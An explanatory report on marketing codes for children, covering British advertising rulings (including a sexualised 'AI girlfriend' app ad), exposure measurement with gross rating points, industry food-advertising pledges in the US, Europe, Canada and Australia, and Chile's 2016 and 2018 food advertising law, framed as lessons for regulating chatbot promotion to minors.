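# Marketing AI products to children: lessons from food and tobacco advertising codes

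## What a marketing code is and how its effect is measured

A marketing code is a set of rules about what companies may advertise, to whom and by what means. Food and tobacco companies have worked under such codes for decades. Quebec has banned commercial advertising to children under 13 since 1980, and in 2010 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), unanimously adopted recommendations on marketing food to children. The recommendations mainly address unhealthy food, meaning food and drink high in fat, sugar or salt. Chatbot companies now advertise in some of the same places as food companies. The older codes provide the closest available evidence on whether similar rules would work for chatbot companies.

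Two British cases from 2025 show what such rules deal with. On 8 March, an ad for Domino's cookies stuffed with a Cadbury Creme Egg ran on YouTube during a Minecraft video on a channel called Milo and Chip. Someone complained to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry-funded body that applies Britain's advertising codes. The code forbids advertisers to direct ads for unhealthy food at under-16s through their choice of medium or context. Domino's replied that it had shown the ad only to signed-in adults and had excluded every channel that YouTube labels as made for kids. The ASA upheld the complaint because the video, which had cartoon lettering and a main character with a high, childlike voice, was likely to appeal to children, and the age settings had not kept the ad away from it.

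On 22 April a player of the mobile game Screw Away 3D saw a video ad for an app called Dialogue: AI Friend Chat Bot. A young-looking AI-generated character sat on a bed and told the viewer, "I'm your AI girlfriend. I'm always here for you." The ASA upheld a complaint that the ad sexualised someone who seemed to be under 18. It based its ruling on how the ad portrayed the character, not on whether children were playing the game, which is the kind of question that decided the Domino's case.

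The ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* defines a chatbot as software that takes input from a user and responds in real time. An AI companion is a chatbot built around a lasting character and a continuing personal relationship with the user. Rijo's *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026) contrasts it with a general assistant, whose task ends once it has answered a question. An AI toy is a doll, robot or other plaything that talks with a child through a chatbot. Character.AI, where users talk to invented or famous characters, is the companion platform most popular with teenagers, according to a presentation by Michael Robb. It barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, but state attorneys general were still citing 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18 in October 2026, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its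 users' chats* (2026).

### Kinds of code and their parts

A voluntary code, also called self-regulation or a pledge, is a set of rules that companies write or sign but have no legal duty to obey. The main American example for food is the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI). Each of its 21 signatories has promised to advertise to children either no food or only foods that meet set nutrition criteria (The New Lede, *Advertising sugary cereals to children needs regulation, report says*, 2025).

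A mandatory rule, such as Quebec's ban on advertising to children, comes from a law or a public regulator, and the state can enforce it. Under co-regulation, an industry body applies the rules and a public regulator can step in if needed. British food advertising now works largely this way, with the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) as the industry body and Ofcom, the communications regulator, as the public one. The ASA published new rules in November 2025 that, according to the industry's Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), reflect provisions of the Communications Act 2003.

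Research does not always distinguish between the three classes. *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing* (Boyland, McGale and colleagues, 2022), a WHO review of food policies, used only two, mandatory and non-mandatory, and counted Britain's television restrictions as mandatory.

Whatever its legal standing, a code has to answer the same six questions. The two British cases give these answers:

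| Question | Domino's cookie | AI Friend Chat Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a child? | A viewer under 16 | A person in the ad who is, or seems to be, under 18 |
| Which products? | Food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar | Any product |
| Which advertisements and media? | Ads directed at under-16s through the choice of medium or context | Any ad within the code's reach, including one inside a game |
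| Who is bound? | The advertiser; Google told the ASA that legal responsibility stays there | The advertiser, Pheon Inc |
| Who checks? | The ASA, after a complaint | The ASA, after a complaint |
| What follows a breach? | An instruction to target future ads properly | An instruction not to run the ad again in that form |

Codes differ a good deal in who counts as a child. A 15-year-old does under the British food rule, but not under Quebec's law or Chile's, which protects children under 14. Codes also need to define which products they cover. For food, they usually use a nutrient profile model, a published scoring rule that determines which foods companies may advertise to children.

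A product's nutrient score can decide whether an advertisement to children is allowed. In January 2018 Kellogg's advertised Coco Pops Granola during the children's programme *Mr Bean*, using Coco the Monkey, the cartoon character it also used for the original Coco Pops. The granola passed the British nutrient test, but the original cereal at that time did not. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) first upheld a complaint, then reversed its decision because it judged that the ad focused on the granola and so did not promote the original cereal. Chatbots have no equivalent score, and the British code covers only advertisements, so the ASA has no say over how a chatbot behaves once a child has installed it.

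### Exposure, power and gross rating points

Boyland and colleagues adopt the WHO's division of marketing's effect into exposure and power. Exposure is how many children see an advertisement and how often. Power is how persuasive its content is, for example through cartoon characters, celebrities or gifts. A code can reduce exposure, for example by keeping ads with Coco the Monkey off children's television, or power, for example by taking the monkey out of the ads.

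Power is the harder of the two to quantify. Vergeer, Gillis and colleagues (2025) attempted it in *The association between exposure to food marketing and dietary intake among youth*, surveying 9,057 people aged 10 to 17 in six countries. Respondents who had recently seen unhealthy food advertised with a character, athlete or famous person had 1.69 times the odds of having eaten fast food the day before, compared with those who had seen no such technique. With an AI companion, the character may be the product itself. Kentucky's attorney general alleges, in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), that Character.AI's chatbots have included figures from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. A rule on the content of advertisements would not cover those chatbots.

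For exposure, television researchers have a standard unit, the gross rating point (GRP): one advertisement reaching 1% of an audience once. Suppose a country has one million children aged 4 to 12, and a cereal ad airs three times, to 80,000 of them, then 50,000, then 20,000. Those airings rate 8, 5 and 2, which makes 15 GRPs. There is a second way to the same figure:

GRPs = reach (the percentage of the audience that saw the ad at least once) × average number of viewings among those who saw it

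If the 150,000 viewings came from 100,000 different children, reach is 10% and the average is 1.5 viewings, which again gives 10 × 1.5 = 15 GRPs. Dividing GRPs by 100 gives the average number of viewings per child in the whole population, here 0.15. Pauzé and Potvin Kent (2021), in *Children's measured exposure to food and beverage advertising on television in Toronto*, used ratings data in this way to estimate how many food ads the average child aged 2 to 11 saw. The total does not show how evenly the viewings are spread, since 15 GRPs can come from 15% of children seeing an ad once or from 1% seeing it 15 times.

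Many evaluations have no audience data, so they count advertisements or report the share of food ads that are for unhealthy products. These measures can give different results. In the invented case below, a code takes effect and food companies cut back on advertising. The two right-hand columns differ only in where the remaining ads for unhealthy products run.

| | Before the code | After, in little-watched slots | After, in popular family shows |
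|---|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy food ads broadcast | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Other food ads broadcast | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Unhealthy share of food ads | 60% | 83% | 83% |
| Average rating of each unhealthy ad among children | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GRPs for unhealthy food | 120 | 50 | 200 |
| Unhealthy ads seen by the average child | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In both outcomes, the count improves and the share worsens. Only the gross rating points (GRPs) show that children see less than half as many unhealthy ads in one outcome and two-thirds more in the other.

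Austria relies on self-regulation. *Children still exposed to high rates of unhealthy food advertising in Austria* compares 360 hours of television there in 2015 with the same amount in 2024. Food ads fell from 5.3 to 4.3 an hour. In 2015, 67.9% of general-audience food ads and 96.5% of child-targeted ones were for unhealthy products, compared with 81.8% of food ads in 2024, though the two studies used different nutrition criteria. Neither the number of ads per hour nor the unhealthy share measures how many children were watching.

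In *Effect of Restrictions on Television Food Advertising to Children*, British researchers Adams, Tyrrell and colleagues (2012) recorded every ad in one region for a week before and a week after the 2007 television restrictions, and linked each ad to the number of people who watched it. Even with audience data, the measured effect depends on the denominator. According to *Associations between exposure to advertising of foods high in fats*, unhealthy products made up a larger share of the food advertising that children aged 4 to 15 saw after the restrictions, but an unchanged share of all the advertising they saw. Both can be true if food ads made up a smaller share of all the advertising they saw.

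A study's results also depend on which programmes it includes. In NPR's *Families buy more sugary cereal if advertising targets kids, not adults* (2025), the CFBAI's vice president, Daniel Range, defended the pledge by citing a dramatic fall in children's exposure to cereal ads on children's programmes. This does measure exposure, but it leaves out the ads children see during family programmes. The strongest studies track several measures. *Restricting child-directed ads is effective, but adding a time-based ban is better*, an evaluation of Chile's law, tracks both the number of unhealthy food ads and children's GRPs, and finds that the number of ads fell after the law took effect.

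Online platforms choose ads for each user, so researchers have no common schedule to sample. *Would Reducing Children's Exposure to Food Advertising Prevent Unhealthy Weight Gain?* (Boyland, 2025) describes studies that record children's screens instead. In Mexico, 347 children and adolescents each recorded 45 minutes online and saw food marketing at a median rate of 2.7 times an hour. In Australia, 95 teenagers recorded their phone screens over three days, and the median was 17.4 times an hour. The gap is probably due partly to differences in method and partly to differences between the countries. Companies' spending figures are a poor substitute because they miss some digital advertising and can't be converted into numbers of children reached. Anyone who tries to measure how often minors see promotions for chatbots will face the same difficulty.

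### What children understand of advertising

Most codes for children assume that a young child cannot judge an advertisement as an adult would. The usual reasons, as Vergeer and colleagues summarise them, are that children have a limited grasp of persuasive intent and often cannot tell advertising from other content. Developmental psychologists generally describe two steps, at approximate ages drawn mostly from research on television. By about five, many children can tell a commercial from a programme. Understanding that the commercial is trying to sell them something tends to come later, from around seven or eight, and keeps developing into the teenage years. Advertising that blends into a game or an influencer's video removes the cues that younger children rely on.

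This sequence helps to explain why many codes stop at age 12 or 13. But knowing that something is an advertisement does not stop it from working. A teenager still has to notice the selling attempt at the time and care enough to resist it. Much advertising also works by making a product familiar or likeable, which can happen even when the viewer knows who paid for the message.

The studies in Boyland's review fit this account. Irish researchers showed adolescents fictional Facebook feeds. The participants looked longer at posts for unhealthy food than at other posts, remembered more of the brands, and rated peers more favourably when those peers' feeds contained such posts. In an American survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, 70% reported engaging with food brands on social media. An experiment in Uruguay came closer to measuring eating than these studies of recall and engagement did. It randomly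 assigned 433 adolescents to see a burger ad, a salad ad, a clothing ad or no ad, then had them choose from a mock menu. The ad's influence was greatest among boys who already ate burgers regularly.

None of these studies tested advertising for AI products. A 15-year-old can recognise an advertisement and still respond to it, and this is plausibly also true of a promotion that offers friendship, although how strong the response would be is unknown.

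### From advertisement to diet and weight

The case for restricting food advertising depends on a sequence of effects. A child sees an ad, comes to like the product, asks a parent for it or buys it, eats more of it and over time gains weight. Evidence for the early steps is good. Boyland reports that children in experiments ate on average 57.7 kcal more after seeing food advertising than after a control exposure. That is about a third to a half of the daily surplus, 110 to 165 kcal, that researchers estimate children need to gain excess weight. The comparison assumes that the extra eating happens every day and that children don't make up for it by eating less later. Studies that measure only immediate intake can't test either assumption.

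Advertising can affect children's diets through what their parents buy. *What's on the Menu?*, an economic analysis of policies on young people's sugar consumption, notes that adults in the household buy most of the sugar children eat, and treats how far advertising distorts decisions as uncertain. If adults do the buying, the ads they see matter too, but children can influence purchases by asking for products. Among 2,260 British children aged 7 to 11, those who watched more commercial television asked for, bought and ate more unhealthy food, and the link between viewing and body mass index ran through those requests. The cereal study that NPR covered likewise tied household purchases to advertising aimed at children rather than adults, though Range objected that its data stopped in 2017.

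The evidence is weakest on weight itself. Boyland finds few studies that follow children over time and few that record weight. One study that did follow children over time, aged 8 to 12, linked their reported exposure to influencer marketing with how many unhealthy drinks they consumed two years later. Surveys taken at a single point in time are more common and harder to interpret. In the six-country survey, young people who reported seeing more ads for an unhealthy food were more likely to have eaten it the day before, except for snacks in Mexico. But people who like fast food may notice and remember its advertising better, and online platforms may show them more of it.

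Boyland nonetheless argues that the relationship between food advertising and childhood obesity meets all the criteria epidemiologists typically use to infer a cause, including consistency, plausibility and experimental support. That is a reasonable judgement about the direction of the effect, but its size is much less certain, and Boyland accepts that it may be impossible to isolate advertising's own contribution to weight gain. The most recent global synthesis of policy evaluations in the review contains no study that measured body weight. Estimates of what a restriction would do for obesity therefore come from models that project the experimental effects on eating forward. One such model predicted that ending unhealthy food advertising on British television before 9 pm would cut children's intake by 9.1 kcal a day and the number of overweight children by 3.6%. Evaluations of codes already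 in force have had to rely on earlier outcomes, mainly what children see and what households buy.

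## Voluntary food codes and children's exposure

Researchers have evaluated voluntary codes more often than any other kind of food marketing rule. Of the 44 studies in the review by Boyland and colleagues, 28 cover voluntary codes, and 26 of those concern industry pledges in the United States (14 studies), Canada (5), Australia (4) and the European Union (3). The pledges differ in detail but work in much the same way, and the American one is the best documented.

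### From signature to compliance report

The Council of Better Business Bureaus, a business association, launched the American pledge, the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI), in November 2006 with ten companies, including Coca-Cola, Kellogg's and McDonald's. Earlier that year the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, had urged food companies to strengthen self-regulation. The first commitment was loose, requiring signatories to devote at least half of their advertising to children to healthier choices or to messages about nutrition and healthy lifestyles, according to the trade publication Just Food.

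The current commitment is stricter. Each company signs a contract with BBB National Programs, the non-profit that now runs the scheme, and publishes a pledge covering media directed primarily to children under 13. It pledges either not to advertise food in those media or to advertise only products that meet the nutrition criteria. A television programme counts as child-directed if, when the company buys the slot, children aged 2 to 12 are expected to make up at least 30% of the audience. Each year the company reports on its own child-directed advertising. BBB National Programs checks the reports against audience data and its own sample of channels, websites and apps, then publishes the results. *CFBAI Core Principles, 8th Edition* (2026) allows BBB National Programs to expel a company that keeps breaking its pledge and to notify the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator.

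The table compares the main definitions in the American, European, Canadian and Australian pledges. Australia had one pledge for grocery companies and another for fast-food chains.

| Pledge | Child | Children's programme | Acceptable food |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CFBAI (2006) | Under 12; under 13 since 2023 | Up to 50% children in the audience, depending on the company; 35% from 2010; 30% since 2021 | Each company's own criteria; common criteria since 2014 |
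| EU Pledge (2007) | Under 12; later under 13 | 50% children; later 35%, then 30% | Each company's own criteria; common criteria from the end of 2014 |
| Canadian Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative (2008) | Under 12 | At first, each company's own cut-off | Each company's own criteria; common criteria by 2016 |
| Australia: grocery companies (2009) | Under 12 | 50% children; later 35% | Each company's own criteria, based on scientific or government standards |
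| Australia: fast-food chains (2009) | Under 14 | 50% children; later 35% | Common criteria written for the industry |

In every case the companies or their trade bodies wrote or commissioned the nutrition criteria. According to *Protecting Children From Harmful Food Marketing*, the foods that the first American signatories classed as "better-for-you" included high-sugar cereals, some toaster pastries, and drinks that were only 10% fruit juice and had 16 grams of sugar in a small serving.

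Under common criteria, companies could no longer set their own standards, but the industry still chose the criteria. *Inverting the pyramid! Extent and quality of food advertised on Austrian television* (Missbach, Weber and colleagues, 2015) describes the European version. It excludes soft drinks and sugar-based products altogether. For other categories, it limits energy, sodium, saturated fat and sugar, and gives credit for components such as fibre or calcium. The American criteria have a similar structure. After they took effect in 2014, 85% of the products that signatories said they might advertise to children still failed to meet the World Health Organization's guidelines.

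### The fall in advertising on American television

That 85% figure appears in *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* (Powell, Leider and colleagues, 2024), the most complete study of American exposure. In 2009, early in the pledge, children aged 2 to 11 still saw more than 4,000 food ads a year. On children's programmes, 98% of the signatories' food and drink ads they saw were for products high in saturated fat, trans fat, sugar or sodium.

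For later years, Powell and colleagues used ratings from a national panel averaging 41,000 households. Between 2013 and 2022, the number of food and restaurant ads the average child aged 6 to 11 saw each year fell 78.5%, from 4,860 to 1,046. Excluding restaurant ads, the share of food and drink ads for products that exceeded limits proposed by federal agencies in 2011 also fell, from 82.3% to 68.4%. Multiplying that share by the number of food and drink ads gives a fall from roughly 2,600 ads a year for products over the limits to fewer than 400.

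The pledge may not have caused this large reduction, because children were also watching less television. Between 2013 and 2020, the time that children under nine spent on traditional television fell by more than half. Comparing signatories with other companies helps to separate the pledge's effect from that of the general decline in viewing, which should affect both groups. The table below uses the study's figures for ages 6 to 11 and defines children's programmes as those where at least 35% of viewers are aged 2 to 11. The figures for other programmes come from subtraction.

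| Ads seen per child per year | 2013 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories, children's programmes | 1,293 | 27 | −98% |
| Other companies, children's programmes | 452 | 25 | −94% |
| Signatories, other programmes | 1,575 | 435 | −72% |
| Other companies, other programmes | 1,540 | 558 | −64% |

The pledge appears to explain only part of the drop in advertising on children's programmes, with falling audiences and a general move of advertising budgets away from television explaining much of the rest. Signatories cut back more than other companies, as they would if the pledge worked, but they also cut back more on other programmes, which the pledge does not restrict. Companies that had made no pledge also almost disappeared from children's programmes.

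Average exposure also differs between groups of children. In 2022, Black children aged 6 to 11 saw 72% more food ads than White children of the same age. They watched 62% more television, which accounts for most of the gap.

### Why compliance can be nearly complete

The *Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative Annual Report 2024* (Range and Fentonmiller, 2025), written by two people who run the scheme at BBB National Programs, puts signatories' compliance on television at 99.4%. Two years earlier, the average child was still seeing more than 400 of the signatories' television ads a year. Both figures can be right because the first measures compliance with the code and the second measures how many ads children see.

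The compliance rate is the share of all the signatories' advertising spots that pass. A spot passes if the food meets the nutrition criteria or if children under 13 make up less than 30% of the measured audience. A chocolate ad during a family talent show therefore complies, however many children are watching, if enough adults are watching too. The large number of spots on adult programmes also raises the score. A company that ran 990 chocolate ads during evening dramas and 10 during cartoons would score 99%, even though every ad it ran on a children's programme broke its pledge.

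BBB National Programs applies one part of the test more strictly than it has to. The pledge depends on the audience a company expects when it buys the slot, but the published rate is based on the audience that actually watched. Range and Fentonmiller add that most failures occurred outside children's networks. So there is no reason to think that signatories are hiding breaches on children's television. The pledge is limited by what it covers, since 94% of the signatories' ads that children aged 6 to 11 saw in 2022 ran outside children's programmes.

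Signatories promise not to direct any food advertising to children under six, even for products that meet the nutrition criteria. Yet children aged 2 to 5 saw 1,035 food ads in 2022, almost exactly as many as older children. Signatories placed about 42% of those ads, nearly all on programmes the promise does not cover.

The nutrition criteria leave a second gap because companies can choose to advertise the least healthy products that pass. Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023), in *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*, compared the 245 products on the scheme's approved list in 2020 with what signatories advertised on children's channels in 2021. They scored each food from 0 to 100 with the nutrient profile model behind Britain's television rules, which bar foods scoring 62 or less. The approved foods that companies advertised had a median score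 of 47, compared with 72 for those they did not advertise. Yogurts made up more than half of the approved foods but under 2% of the food and drink ads that children saw on these channels. Cereals made up 13% of the approved foods and 43% of those ads. Signatories also listed milk but did not advertise it on these channels.

A pledge binds only the companies that sign it. From January to July 2024, signatories placed 30% of the food ads on 11 American children's networks, down from 71% in the equivalent count for 2022. Restaurants and sweet makers outside the scheme had become the main advertisers. Membership can also lapse. When Kellogg's split in two in late 2023, the snack company Kellanova joined the scheme, but WK Kellogg, which took the American cereal brands, was not a signatory in 2024.

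### Results from Germany, Canada and Australia

Under the EU Pledge, each company was at first largely free to decide which levels of fat, sugar and salt it would not advertise to children, according to the German science news service idw. Studies of the pledge therefore had no fixed standard to use. Effertz and Wilcke (2011), in *Do television food commercials target children in Germany?*, sorted advertised products into healthy "core" foods and all others, a division that did not depend on the companies' limits.

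Landwehr and Hartmann, of the University of Bonn, later tested German advertising against both the pledge's criteria and the British nutrient profile model. They recorded ten networks on a weekday and a weekend day in October 2011 and again in October 2014, and found 697 food and drink ads aimed at children. The number fell between the two dates, including among non-signatories, so here too something other than the pledge probably contributed, unless the pledge had changed habits across the whole industry. Landwehr reported in a university summary that by October 2014 almost all commercials on children's television met the companies' own criteria.

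Missbach and colleagues reached an apparently opposite result in neighbouring Austria in the same year. They found that 95.9% of food ads aimed at children failed at least one of the pledge's common criteria, and that signatories had placed about two-thirds of those ads. Timing explains part of the difference, because companies had until the end of 2014 to adopt the common criteria and the Austrian ads were recorded that February and March. The definition of a children's ad probably explains more. The Austrian team counted any ad with features such as animation or a child's voice, whatever programme it ran in, while Landwehr's remark concerned children's television. A signatory that moved a cartoon ad to a family programme could therefore pass the German test but still fail the Austrian one.

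More recent criticism concerns the codes' nutrition criteria. The campaign group foodwatch (2026) reported that 85% of the products that EU Pledge signatories advertise to children would fail WHO criteria. Foodwatch campaigns for legal restrictions, but its figure matches the figure for American products a decade earlier.

Canada's food advertising pledge covered children under 12 but not teenagers, so it provides a rough test of whether a pledge helps the age group it covers. Pauzé and Potvin Kent found that the average Toronto child saw 170 food ads in May 2011, 150 in May 2013, 162 in May 2016 and 136 in May 2019. Signatories adopted common nutrition criteria between May 2013 and May 2016, so *The effectiveness of the food and beverage industry's self-established uniform nutrition criteria* (Potvin Kent, Smith and colleagues, 2018) compared how healthy the advertised products were in those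 two months. The total number of ads that children saw rose by 8% over the same period.

Teenagers' exposure to food ads on television fell by 31%, from 221 ads in May 2011 to 154 in May 2016, according to *Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television among Canadian Adolescents*, while children's fell by 5%. The pledge did not cover teenagers, so exposure can change this much without one. This does not prove that the pledge failed, because teenagers may have given up television faster than children. The mix of products also changed. Between 2011 and 2019, children saw 12.7 fewer yogurt ads a month and 5.4 more fast-food ads, so part of the overall decline was in advertising for foods that are often healthy.

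Canada's advertising industry has since moved to a broader code. In April 2026, the law firm Fasken reported that Ad Standards, the industry's self-regulatory body, had replaced the earlier code. The new code's title refers to the "restriction" of food advertising to children rather than to "responsible" advertising.

The Australian evaluations have a stronger design than most. Three of the four compared signatories with other companies before and after the pledges began, which helps separate the pledges' effect from changes that affected all companies. Boyland and colleagues noted in 2022 that evaluations of self-regulation had not found a meaningful reduction in children's exposure to unhealthy food marketing.

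### Austrian television in December 2022

The most detailed recent study of television under a voluntary system is *Children still exposed to high rates of unhealthy food advertising in Austria*, published in February 2026. Austria has two layers of self-regulation. The EU Pledge covers 23 large companies. The 2021 version of the advertising industry's code of ethics covers ads shown immediately before, during or after programmes aimed at children under 12, and the industry's council applies it when someone complains. Also in 2021, a national commission published a nutrient profile model for children's advertising, but no rule requires companies to use it.

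Between 7 and 18 December 2022, the researchers recorded five channels popular with children and teenagers, each from 6 am to midnight on two weekdays and two weekend days. The 360 hours contained 9,099 ads. Food and drink made up 1,548 of them, or 17.0%, second only to toys. Under the WHO's nutrient profile model for Europe, 81.8% of the food ads were for products that companies should not market to children. Under the stricter Austrian model, the figure was 83.8%.

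The timing of the ads closely follows the wording of the code. Most channels showed no food ads during young children's programming, for example between 6 and 10 am. Food ads became more frequent through the day and peaked in the evening, when many children are still watching. Children's peak viewing hours in the study were 4 to 10 pm and parts of the morning and early afternoon. Products that failed the WHO model made up 84.2% of food ads after 6 pm, slightly more than the 79.4% before. The Disney Channel, which is aimed at children, showed 1.1 food ads an hour, compared with 9.4 on PRO7, a general channel that is also popular with young viewers.

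One would expect this pattern if companies kept to a rule about children's programmes, but it does not prove that the rule caused it. Toy companies might outbid food companies for morning slots even without the rule.

The content of the ads suggests a gap in the code, which does not cover adolescents. Among food ads with elements that appeal to teenagers, 97.4% were for products that failed the WHO model, compared with 76.7% of ads without elements appealing to children or teenagers. Friendship was a theme in 18.2% of ads for products that failed the model and 0.7% of ads for permitted products. The former also showed teenagers and young adults more often, but celebrities and brand characters appeared more often in ads for permitted products. The researchers suggest that advertisers may have responded to self-regulation by turning to adolescents, but a single round of recordings cannot establish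 such a shift.

Another 8.9% of the food ads were brand advertising, which promotes a company without showing a particular product. Because a nutrient test can't be applied to such an ad, the researchers scored the most prominent product on the company's homepage instead, and 83.3% of the brand ads failed.

The comparison of these results with the earlier Austrian recordings by Missbach and colleagues labels the two samples 2015 and 2024, but the recordings date from early 2014 and December 2022. The apparent fall in food ads per hour and the apparent rise in the share of those ads for unhealthy food are both uncertain.

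The hourly rate depends on which channels the researchers chose. The first team recorded six channels until 9 pm. The second recorded five until midnight, dropping two large general channels and adding the Disney Channel, which carries little food advertising. Without the Disney Channel, the later rate is about 5.1 an hour, close to the earlier 5.3. The samples also come from different months, with the second recorded in the weeks before Christmas.

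The unhealthy share depends on how each study classified food. The first study's figure of 67.9% combines two broad food groups from Austria's dietary guidelines, snacks and sweets (49.1%) and convenience food (18.8%). The later study scored each product's nutrients, so a sweetened yogurt would count as dairy in the first study but could fail in the second. The safest conclusion is that there is no sign of a large improvement over nearly nine years of self-regulation.

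### The industry's case and the 2026 revisions

Range and Fentonmiller argue that critics blame the American pledge for failing at something it was never meant to do. Its purpose is to change advertising directed at children, and they state openly that it is not meant to address what children see during prime-time shows or sporting events. Judged by that purpose, its record is good. The share of signatories that directed no food advertising to children rose from about a fifth in 2011 to more than three-quarters by 2024. The pledge introduced nutrition standards where none had existed, and companies changed recipes to meet them. Children's meals in signatories' ads now come with low-fat milk or juice instead of soda.

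They also point out that SuperAwesome, a large publisher of children's digital content, accepts food ads only for products that meet the scheme's criteria, even from advertisers that haven't signed. They argue that exposure on children's programmes has fallen faster than young viewers have moved from television to digital media. That is true of television viewing as a whole, but children's channels may have lost viewers faster than television in general. The 94% fall among non-signatories on the same programmes suggests that they did.

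The other main argument is flexibility, since companies can update a pledge faster than a legislature can amend a law. The latest update took effect on 1 January 2026. FoodNavigator's *Food companies further limit advertising to children across digital media* (2026) described it as a tightening of the rules that followed a report by researchers that two-thirds of children had seen branded content for sweets, fast food and other unhealthy products on YouTube.

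The programme's own documents describe a smaller change. The new text names streaming services, podcasts, video-sharing sites and gaming platforms as covered media, but BBB National Programs' *Notes on Updates to CFBAI's Core Principles, 8th Edition* (2026) explains that the pledge already applied to them. The new text also states that signatories may use influencers to promote food to children only if the food meets the nutrition criteria. It commits signatories to using digital targeting tools that, according to the *Notes*, they already used. BBB National Programs' press release of 29 January 2026 likewise calls the commitment on targeting "restated".

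The more important part of the revision is the definition of a child-directed ad online. An ad now falls under the pledge in any of these cases:

- Children aged 2 to 12 make up at least 30% of the expected audience, according to reliable data.
- The advertiser targets an age group that includes children under 13, or content that its publisher has labelled as made for children.
- The advertiser has no reliable data showing that children are below 30% of the audience, cannot show that it reliably excluded under-13s, and has placed the ad in content that appears to be aimed at children.

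All three conditions in the last case must hold, so good age targeting can exempt an ad from the pledge even when the video around it plainly appeals to children. The ASA found a breach in the Domino's cookie case despite the company's precautions. Under the American text, the same precautions would probably have been enough of a defence, even if a child was watching on a parent's account.

Some of the wording is strict. An advertiser that lets its ad reach users of unknown age cannot claim to have excluded children. In the report on 2024, BBB National Programs presumed that ads on any platform that restricted access by under-13s were not directed to children. The new principles limit that presumption to platforms with valid age verification. But signatories need only use targeting tools "where available and appropriate", and the rule on licensed characters does not apply to characters a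 company owns.

The revision also separates advertising from content that others make independently. A video in which a YouTuber eats a chocolate bar counts as advertising only if the company paid for it or supplied the bar in return for promotion. This distinction probably explains why the two sides describe YouTube so differently. Range and Fentonmiller cite a study of children aged 3 to 8 that found no food ads on YouTube Kids. On the main site, the children who saw any food ads saw an average of one. FoodNavigator's two-thirds figure covers branded content, a wider category. A child may respond to both in the same way, but only advertising can breach the pledge.

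UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, says voluntary updates of this kind are not enough and wants tighter, mandatory restrictions, according to BakeryandSnacks' *As food brands tweak child marketing rules, UNICEF's playbook still holds* (April 2026). Independent evidence on the revised pledge will take time, because American research on digital exposure has barely begun. *TikTok and YouTube fuel rise in junk food advertising to kids* (Zimmerman, 2026) covers a *JAMA Pediatrics* study, published only in November 2026, that is described as the first in the United States to examine young people's exposure to food marketing across digital platforms.

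Range and Fentonmiller describe chatbots and other generative AI features in games and apps as new ways to advertise food to children. The 2026 principles do not mention chatbots, but their list of digital media is open-ended, so BBB National Programs could apply the pledge to a signatory's ad in a chatbot.

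## Mandatory food advertising rules and children's exposure

By 2022, nearly all the signatories' food ads that American children saw on television ran during programmes the pledge did not cover. A law that restricts only children's programmes leaves the same gap. In 2016, Chile restricted food advertising during children's programmes and the use of content that appeals to children. Two years later, it banned unhealthy food ads on all television for most of the day. Researchers measured what children saw after each step.

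### Chile's law of 2016 and the daytime ban of 2018

Chile's food law applies to products with added sugar, fat or salt that exceed limits on energy, sugars, saturated fat or sodium. From June 2016, companies could not advertise these products in programmes made for under-14s, or in any programme where children made up at least 20% of the audience. They also could not use child-directed content, such as cartoon characters, child actors, toys or games, in ads for these products during any programme. This ban covers brands' own characters, such as Tony the Tiger. In June 2018 the government also banned all television ads for these products between 6 am and 10 pm.

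As well as restricting advertising, the law required warning labels on the front of packets and banned sales of the labelled products in schools. Its nutrient limits tightened in three stages. The limit for sugar in solid food fell from 22.5 grams per 100 grams in 2016 to 10 grams in 2019.

The main evaluation, *Restricting child-directed ads is effective, but adding a time-based ban is better*, uses recordings of eight channels from 6 am to midnight each April and May from 2016 to 2019. Four were national broadcasters and four were cable channels popular with young viewers. For each month, the researchers built an artificial week by choosing one of its Mondays at random, then one of its Tuesdays, and so on. This makes it less likely that one large campaign or a holiday distorts the sample.

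Trained coders noted every ad that showed a recognisable food and looked for child-directed features. Nutritionists then matched the foods to their labels. They judged all four years by the strictest limits, which took effect in June 2019, after the last recordings. This makes the measure consistent, but some of the ads it counts as unhealthy were legal when they ran. The table gives the number of unhealthy food ads in an average week.

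| Unhealthy food ads per week | 2016, before the law | 2017, first step | 2018, first step | 2019, with daytime ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,948 | 1,136 | 1,237 | 697 |
| In programmes for or popular with children | 535 | 382 | 291 | 123 |
| With child-directed content | 1,493 | 879 | 1,015 | 498 |
| 6 am to 10 pm | 1,593 | 935 | 1,019 | 540 |
| 10 pm to midnight | 356 | 201 | 218 | 157 |

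Exposure fell even more than the number of ads. The audience ratings covered children aged 4 to 12, slightly younger than the group the law protects. In 2016 unhealthy food ads reached 303 gross rating points (GRPs) a day in this age group, or about three ads per child. Exposure was 57% lower after the first step and 73% lower after the second, at 81 GRPs, or less than one ad per child. In programmes for or popular with children, it fell from 91 GRPs to 9. In all other programmes it fell from 212 to 72, so by 2019 these programmes accounted for almost nine-tenths of the remaining exposure.

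The evaluation attributes the further fall after 2018 to the daytime ban. But the nutrient limits also tightened in June 2018, the month the ban began, so some foods that companies could advertise to children under the 2016 limits became subject to every part of the law. Because the evaluation applies the 2019 limits throughout, it cannot separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the stricter limits.

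The first step also reduced advertising more widely than its wording required. Between 2016 and 2017, ads for unhealthy food fell by 29% in programmes for or popular with children and by 47% in other programmes, where only the ads' content was restricted. Ads with child-directed content fell by 41%, and those without it fell by 44%, even though companies could still run the latter on general programmes. Companies seem to have withdrawn whole campaigns instead of editing or moving them. The warning labels may have made some products less attractive to promote, and new recipes brought others under the limits.

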